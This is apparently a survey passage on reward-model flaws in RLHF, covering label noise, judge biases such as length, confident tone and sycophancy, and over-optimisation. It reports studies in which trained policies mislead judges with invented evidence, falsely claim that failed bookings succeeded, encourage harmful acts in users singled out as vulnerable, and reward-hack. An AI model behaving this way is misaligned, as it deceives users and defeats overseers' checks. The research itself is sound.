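
| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
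|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One flip rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best rival without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best rival with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Correcting for a single flip rate recovered only part of the loss, as expected when the planted rates vary. Competing methods that used clean labels did hardly better than those that didn't, so CleanRM's advantage seems to come from how it uses the labels. In a test on UltraFeedback, about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data, was enough to get most of the benefit.

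Enlarging the reward model helped less than correcting it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, an uncorrected reward model built on Llama reached 0.64 with 8 billion parameters and 0.67 with 70 billion, while CleanRM reached 0.78 with 8 billion. Pan and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning against the corrected reward models, whereas most tests of the other remedies used DPO. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy rose from 0.67 to 0.79.

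The clean labels in these tests were the original labels before anyone flipped them, so they were correct by definition. In practice, a developer would have to buy such labels from experts or collect repeated judgments. If the experts prefer long or agreeable answers as much as the annotators do, CleanRM will calibrate everything else to that preference as if it were correct.

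## Experiments on what models learn from biased judges

Human judges' preferences for long, confident or agreeable answers form a pattern that a policy can learn, unlike randomly flipped labels. Most experiments that test for these preferences in trained models date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old. Researchers have since repeated some of the measurements, mainly those of agreeableness.

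### Length

The preference for longer answers is often slight in the labels. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three sets of comparisons: human judgments of answers to open questions (WebGPT), pairs of technical answers ranked by votes on Stack Exchange, and pairs of chatbot replies in which a language model had written one reply to be worse (RLCD). In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won 56% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a reward bonus of only 0.23.

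The reward models relied on length much more heavily than this. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT question, length and reward had an average correlation of 0.72. Throughout training, the reward models gave close to even odds on most comparisons, and their few strong predictions mostly followed length, even when this made them wrong. Length is probably much easier to learn than whether an answer is right.

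Singhal and colleagues then trained policies with seven billion parameters against these reward models. They sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and measured how much reward rose within each group, since any rise there must come from something other than length.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins | 56% | 60% | 63% |
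| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a little unreliable, because answers got so much longer during training that few from before and after fell in the same length group. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. The Stack Exchange policy was already writing close to the length limit, so it had less room to gain reward by writing longer answers.

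One experiment replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of language models, standing in for human judges, preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on three datasets. After ordinary RLHF, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

The WebGPT results suggest that RLHF taught these models more than length, and that the panel didn't simply prefer long answers. The policy trained on length wrote only 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the ordinary RLHF policy. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. So the length reward must have improved the answers in some way other than making them longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy lengthened its answers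 by adding detail.

The remedies for length bias had mixed results. On WebGPT, strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling rewards and skipping long answers during training each cut the average answer to 120–128 tokens, and the resulting policies won 45–49% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF. An explicit length penalty stopped the reward from rising at all on two of the three datasets.

Balancing the data by length gave the best single result. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack Exchange, the resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens and beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the balanced reward model picked the preferred answer 53% of the time, down from 62%. On RLCD, the correlation between its scores and length barely fell.

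Length is still a concern in recent work. Cao et al. and Huang et al. reported length-adjusted win rates, which make the evaluation fairer but do not change the training labels.

### Confident tone

People can miss factual errors in answers that sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), language models answered requests under hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of about 60 answers for each tone.

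| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers had the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in them. The samples are small, and the researchers concede that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. Still, crowdworkers reported fewer errors where the researchers found more, which would be hard to explain by chance alone.

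Clearer instructions may not solve this, because the instructions for marking errors already included a checklist and told people to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. People who had worked through the checklist gave overall scores that depended more on the errors they had marked. But the checklist can't help with errors people fail to notice, and a confident tone makes errors easier to miss.

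The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is much weaker. Assertiveness scores had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, so a reward model could easily learn to reward assertiveness. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. But the two models differ in size, data and much else, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They also think Command suggests that quality can improve without a matching rise in assertiveness.

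### Agreement with the user

Researchers have followed the bias toward agreeing with the user most closely from labels to trained models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71% of human choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

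Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer judges preferred, and truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but with a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a feature with a six-point effect by 11.

Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against the reward model behind Claude 2 had mixed effects. Anthropic had trained this reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. When the researchers used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, the model increasingly repeated such mistakes and tailored its feedback to what users said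 they liked. Some of this behaviour preceded reinforcement learning, so human comparisons can't be the only cause.

Sharma and colleagues put a short exchange in front of each conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers, then had the same reward model score the result. Best-of-N selection with these scores consistently gave less sycophantic answers. The reward model evidently contained information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

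They also gave people and the reward model a harder test, using 266 common misconceptions and very persuasive answers that endorsed them. The reward model scored the persuasive answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers had no internet access and, unlike many real users, had not expressed the mistaken belief themselves.

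#### Newer measurements

More recent data show a weaker and less uniform bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows the share of comparisons won by the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share won by the answer that agreed less.

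| Claims | Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and mostly occurs where agreeing is appropriate. That conclusion fits HH-RLHF fairly well but not Chatbot Arena, where the largest margin in the table is for claims the grader judged wrong.

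Arena voters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so this result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that agreement bias is worst when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. The datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of people judging answers to their own prompts.

The bias also persists in reward models and policies. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models and compared a model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The trained version agreed with users' errors more often. Best-of-N selection had reduced agreement on most prompts, so full training again gave a less reassuring result than selection.

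#### Agreement in grading rubrics

Replacing human judges with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. Among the 50 strongest candidates, 76% were linked to overconfidence, so a confident tone can be a problem for AI judges too.

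A language model then wrote a grading rubric for each of the 20 values, using instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. Under the rubric for social harmony, the judge was supposed to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections, even of factual errors. For each value, the researchers trained two models with three billion parameters, one on the value's rubric and the other on a rubric that rewarded its opposite. They tested all the models on prompts where agreement would often be wrong.

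After 10 training steps, the models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposite ones. The gap was 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when training stopped. By then the gap was in the same direction for all 20 values.

The steady growth matters more for long runs than the final size, though nobody knows whether it would have continued. The researchers picked these values because they expected them to cause problems. Among twenty values chosen at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. Before training, a developer could check whether a rubric favors agreement by comparing its scores for a polite correction and a warm endorsement of the same mistake.

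### Judges who can't check the answer

A policy may also learn to make wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on tasks where the researchers knew the correct answers.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct judgments. Each task covered 250 questions. No judge saw the same question twice or knew which version of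 the model they were judging.

The policies had seven billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering policy twice, once with a reward model fitted to other people's untimed judgments of such arguments and once with one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of code to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the students, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The substitute reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other.

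| | Questions, untimed judgments | Questions, Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| True correctness | Barely changed | Barely changed | Barely changed |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In programming, approval rose almost exactly as much as judging errors did. If correctness stayed flat, nearly all the extra approval went to programs that didn't work. On questions with the untimed reward model, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

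The student judges spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the setup, so the result wasn't due to a few people who were easily misled.

The judges' comments help explain what changed. Before RLHF, when the question-answering model was wrong, it often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and cited invented statistics or quotations that looked relevant. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs now often passed all of them.

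Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. Those policies answered correctly more often and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't inevitably make models misleading. The misleading behavior most likely came from the gap between the reward and the truth.

The main objection is that the time limits were severe, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens properly in three minutes. The judges were wrong on about two in five answers even before RLHF, and they would surely have caught more errors with an hour for each question. But commercial annotators also work quickly, and Wen and colleagues point out that users voting on public platforms may spend only a minute. The reward model trained on untimed judgments also led to the largest rise in judging errors, so giving annotators more time during data collection may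 not be enough.

Replacing human opinion with automatic checks avoids the problem only if the checks are thorough. The programming policy in this study learned to mislead people when it was trained with an automatic check that was too easy to pass.

The problem is also difficult to detect afterwards. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. Other proposals would help the judge with AI-written critiques, test cases or debates between models, but Wen and colleagues note that few researchers have tested this kind of help on subtle, misleading errors.

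### Ratings from simulated users

Companies can collect thumbs-up ratings from users for free, and in much larger numbers than paid comparisons. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated how training on these ratings could go wrong. The policy was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the policy trained on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations over several rounds.

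The researchers set up four situations in which a harmful reply could earn a good rating:

- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, rated encouragement highly. The policy learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The policy learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure about trying something harmful, and would be in a better mood later if they did. The policy learned to leave out the risks.
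- Users asked political questions that revealed their views. The policy learned to agree strongly, however extreme those views were.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. In a separate test of the first situation, only some users rewarded encouragement. Even when these users made up 2% of all users, the policy learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them while giving everyone else proper advice.

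This manipulation would be easy to miss. A check of 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users. The manipulative models also often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes the policy learned subtler manipulation that the judge missed.

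The study doesn't measure how many real users would reward such replies, because the researchers decided how the simulated ones would respond. The vulnerable users were also easy to spot, because the researchers had asked for descriptions with traits suggesting that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues themselves call the third situation unrealistic. The study does establish that a policy can learn from a small group's ratings to treat that group differently, so a low average rate of bad feedback isn't very reassuring. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025 is the best-known case of flattery in a deployed model.

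### Who the annotators are

If most annotators share a background, a reward model can learn to treat their habits as signs of quality. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) compared how reward models handled texts in African American Language and in mainstream white American English. The models were about 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences when the texts were in African American Language, and they often gave those texts lower scores. They also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African American Language. This bias may not come only from the annotators, since a reward model starts from a language model trained on far more mainstream English.

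*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. Some models tuned on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal and well-educated people. This may reflect the annotators' influence, but the result doesn't show whether that influence came from their own views or from the company's instructions to them.

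Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a broader pool of annotators as a remedy. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries, found almost no overall preference for agreement. But it also asked people to choose among four answers and aimed to capture diverse values, so the mix of countries may not explain the result.

### Familiar wording and less varied output

Models often give less varied answers after RLHF. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) proposes that annotators contribute to this by favouring text that feels familiar, a preference psychologists have also found in other settings. The paper reports this preference in existing comparison data.

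The effect on training follows from the KL-regularised objective. Suppose annotators add a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to an answer's reward, so that wording the starting policy finds more probable scores higher. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward without the bonus. An exponent above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Take two equally good jokes that the starting policy tells 60% and 40% of the time. Without the bonus they would keep those shares. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 3, and the more familiar joke rises to 77%.

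A modest bias is enough for this. At $\alpha = 0.2$, an answer ten times as probable as an equally good rival would win 61% of comparisons. But a low KL penalty can also reduce variety without any familiarity bias, because it lets the policy concentrate on whatever scores highest. It is therefore uncertain how much of the lost variety is due to annotators.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for several answers, each with its probability, instead of one, without changing the reward. In creative writing this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, which suggests that training had made the less familiar answers rare but hadn't erased them.

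### Lowering the assumed rationality of suspect labels

Most of these remedies deal with one bias at a time. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a more general one. They give every comparison its own rationality parameter $b$, which sets how closely the label should follow the reward:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(b\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big), \qquad b = \sigma\big(k\,[\theta - D]\big).$$

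Here $D$ is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, $\theta$ is the value of $D$ at which $b$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply $b$ falls. The judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question, so an annotator who avoids a well-known trap keeps full influence, while one who falls into it loses most of theirs.

Differences in $b$ between annotators matter more than its overall level. Suppose three annotators choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct one. When the two answers have equal scores, each label pushes toward its chosen answer with a force of $b/2$. The correct answer can end up ahead only if its label has more than three times the $b$ of each of the others. Lowering $b$ equally for everyone would leave the biased answer ahead.

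Horter and colleagues ran experiments on about 29,000 multiple-choice problems covering dozens of textbook biases, such as anchoring on the first number one sees. Their simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A seven-billion-parameter model chose the correct answer 42% of the time before training. Training with a fixed $b$ lowered this to about 2%, whichever value they used, while training with a separate $b$ for each label raised it to 68%.

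The method's success depends on how well the AI judge identifies biased answers. For 21 types of bias, the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, and accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For four types, the judge's performance was close to guessing, and accuracy rose by one percentage point or less. The method also needs some known answers. The researchers used 20 examples of each type of bias to find where the judge's verdicts were systematically backwards, and reversed those verdicts. They also used problems with known answers to choose $k$ and $\theta$.

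The evidence so far comes from simulated annotators and puzzles with correct solutions. The study did not test correcting real labels for bias toward length, tone or flattery. An AI judge might do this badly, since it can have the same biases. It would also have to decide which choices were mistakes.

### When a bias may be a legitimate preference

A longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs. People in Hosking and colleagues' study rated longer answers higher until the answers began to repeat themselves. A model should agree when the user is right, and someone who is grieving may reasonably prefer sympathy to a list of corrections. A developer who penalised length or agreement everywhere would remove some of what people value along with the bias.

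Horter and colleagues accept that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism, but they defend doing so only for errors that psychologists have documented for decades. This defence is convincing for probability puzzles, where most people would change their answer once they saw the mistake, but less so for tone or style, where a careful annotator may still prefer the same answer however long they reflect.

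A reasonable test of bias seems to be whether people would stand by their choice once they knew what they had missed. The students in Wen and colleagues' study wouldn't knowingly approve a program that fails, and a traveller wouldn't be satisfied with a chatbot's booking after learning that it doesn't exist. But people would often stand by a preference for warm wording.

Developers can't ask annotators this question for every label. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest instead sorting comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid and rebalancing only the groups where the answer should correct the user. Their grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items, so the sorting is feasible. They have not yet trained a model on data rebalanced this way.

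## Long optimisation against a fixed reward model

A reward model learns from comparisons of early answers and then scores what the policy writes later. Suppose annotators compare summaries of 20 to 40 words, and the longer ones usually win because they cover more of the text. A reward model that rewards covering the main points and one that rewards length will both predict these choices well. Their scores differ only on summaries that nobody compared, such as 200 words of repetition, and a policy trained against the model that rewards length will eventually write those.

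Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this kind of disagreement. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, and trained five reward models from each copy on the same human comparisons. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when used to pick the best of 16 new answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, their rankings of the policy's answers increasingly diverged, especially under a weak KL penalty. The human comparisons didn't fully determine how to score those answers, so the scores depended partly on chance.

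### Summaries that people judged

Most tests of over-optimisation use a model in place of human judges, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used people. OpenAI's researchers trained a series of policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked annotators to compare the results with the Reddit posters' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, annotators preferred them much less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the annotators' preferences.

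That curve came from an early version of the reward model. A later version shows that a reward model can be close to human judgement overall and still make such errors. When annotators made small edits to improve a summary, the later model preferred the edited version 83% of the time, and a separate group of people did so 84% of the time. When the improvement also made the summary shorter, the model preferred it 63% of the time and people 76%. A policy could therefore still gain reward by writing more than it should.

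### The gold-reward curves

Tracing a curve like this in detail with human judges would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each learned reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

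They optimised in two ways, by picking the best of $n$ samples and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In both cases they used $d$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, to measure how far the policy had moved. Picking the best of 1,000 samples gives a $d$ of about 2.4. In reinforcement learning, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

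With the starting policy's average set to zero, the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the gains run out. Both must be fitted separately for each method and each reward model.

Take the best-of-$n$ curve with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$. The gold reward is 0.9 at $d = 1$ and peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. By $d = 7.5$ it has dropped to 1.9, and at $d = 10$ it is back to zero, so the policy is no better than when it started. The learned reward keeps rising all the way, roughly in line with $d$, and a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress. (Reaching $d = 5$ would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so these constants illustrate the shape and not a realistic run.)

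The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently after its peak than the best-of-$n$ curve does. It peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$ and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-$n$ curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 when $d = 4.5$ and returns to zero at $d = 12.2$. The formula can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope becomes infinite.

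Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This was a good test because curves chosen to fit existing data often fail on new data.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in gold reward, because they only slow its rise. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data, where the correlation between learned and gold reward weakens.

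### More comparisons and larger reward models

With larger reward models, the peak was higher and came at a larger $d$. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was about the same for every reward model size, while $b$ fell smoothly as size increased. In the example above, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from $d = 4.5$ to $d = 10.3$ and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but collecting four times as many new ones helped substantially. A larger policy, with six billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

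Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak should depend on the number of comparisons. In their model, the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

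where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is simple. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and a policy has no information about the rest. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above average, so the gain grows very slowly with the amount of data. Moving the policy further than about $\log(pM)$ brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation, so a developer with more comparisons can afford a larger KL divergence, but only slightly.

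The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$. On that curve, increasing the comparisons from 6,000 to 60,000 raises the peak by about 87% as much as increasing them from 600 to 6,000. The pattern also held when 33.6% of the labels were changed at random, although the fit was a little looser.

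The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement probably came from the variety of prompts, and more labels on the same prompts might bring less. The researchers also did not train a policy. They picked or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 for each prompt, which shows what an ideal optimiser would do with those answers but not what happens over thousands of training steps.

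### Whether the curves hold on newer models

Studies since 2022 have repeatedly found the rise and fall, but fewer have tested the formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the pattern under DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the resulting win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted them about equally well, so these data don't distinguish the two formulas.

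*Better Call Reward* (2026) agrees only in part with the earlier work. It tracked a model during training on 16 legal reasoning tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the learned reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The model had learned to avoid giving a definite answer. Accuracy fell at every checkpoint after the first, with no initial rise, and the recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01. The test set is small, but a fall from 42 correct answers to 28 is hard to attribute to chance.

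*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which the true reward has a single turning point as optimisation increases. The reward can rise to a peak and then fall, or fall to a trough and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that an imperfect reward model need not cause any decline in the true reward. How the true reward changes depends on whether optimisation favours the answers that the reward model overrates.

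In newer models too, a rising learned reward is weak evidence of quality once the policy has moved far enough from its starting point. The formulas come mostly from one set of GPT-3 models, and none of these newer tests fits them to a long reinforcement learning run on a large current model, so they are a poor basis for predicting when quality will peak in such a run.

### KL penalties and early stopping

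In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the size of the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, and at any given distance it raised the learned reward without measurably raising the gold reward. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

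Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models and flipped 25% of the gold labels to match the disagreement among real annotators. With a single reward model, a KL coefficient of 0.2 prevented the decline, but the final policy was considerably worse than it could have been, because a penalty strong enough to prevent bad changes also prevents many good ones.

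Removing the KL penalty can make over-optimisation worse. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output, which doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. Training was stable at a low learning rate, but the policies over-optimised when the rate was ten times higher, while runs with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable. No single KL divergence marked the safe limit for all model sizes. Without the penalty, models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached divergences at which a 2.8-billion-parameter model was already badly over-optimised.

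Early stopping is simpler, but the developer can't tell from the learned reward when to stop. People could judge samples from several points in the run to find where quality peaks. The developer could also set a limit from experience, as DeepSeek did. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company's final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because the company had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where a policy exploits flaws in its reward.

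Even a short phase seems to have produced large gains. Over the final stage, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 62% to 88%, and its Arena-Hard score from 76% to 92%. The Arena-Hard result may be inflated, because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs that another AI model had judged using Arena-Hard's prompt format. Since these labels came from an AI judge, not people, the 400-step limit is evidence about learned rewards in general.

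In an earlier stage of training, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. This also complicates long runs, because a penalty measured from a moving reference limits how fast the policy changes but not how much it changes in total.

Developers can also retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that four rounds of new labels reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a policy stopped improving against a fixed reward model but kept improving when the researchers retrained the reward model.

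### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, on the theory that it is harder for a policy to fool all of them at once. Suppose four reward models give one answer 1 point and a fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give a second answer 1.5. Averaging the scores puts the first answer ahead, 2 to 1.5. Taking the lowest score puts it behind, 1 to 1.5, and so does subtracting half the variance from the average, 0 to 1.5.

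Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with five reward models trained on the same data and differing only in random seed. In best-of-$n$ selection with 25% of the labels flipped, averaging still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules prevented it. Ensembles achieved a final gold reward about 75% higher than a single reward model when labels were flipped, and about 30% higher when they were clean. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and with a KL coefficient of 0.01 they stopped it completely with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large.

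Eisenstein and colleagues had less success with ensembles trained on human labels. The ensembles beat single reward models, and they worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. But some errors survived because every member had learned them. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chatbots trained for helpfulness overused stock formats.

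The difference between the two studies fits the distinction between random error and systematic bias. The planted errors in the first study were random flips, which leave each reward model with somewhat different mistakes. When human annotators like a stock format, every reward model in the ensemble learns the same preference, and no rule for combining their scores can remove it.

Ensembles also take more computation to run than a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, including ensembles whose members share most of their weights, and single reward models made by averaging the weights of several. But sharing weights probably makes the members' errors more alike.

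### When a KL penalty fails completely

A KL penalty penalises unusual behaviour on average, but a policy can misbehave very rarely and still get a large reward if the reward model's error is big enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can make the penalty ineffective when the learned reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential.

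Suppose an answer from the starting policy has a $1/t^3$ chance of scoring above $t$. If the policy changes so that 0.5% of its answers score above 1,000 and the rest stay the same, the average reward rises by at least 5, but the KL divergence is only about 0.07. If instead 0.005% of answers score above 100,000, the average still rises by at least 5 and the KL divergence is about 0.001. With rarer answers and higher scores, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence. If the high scores are errors, the true reward hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

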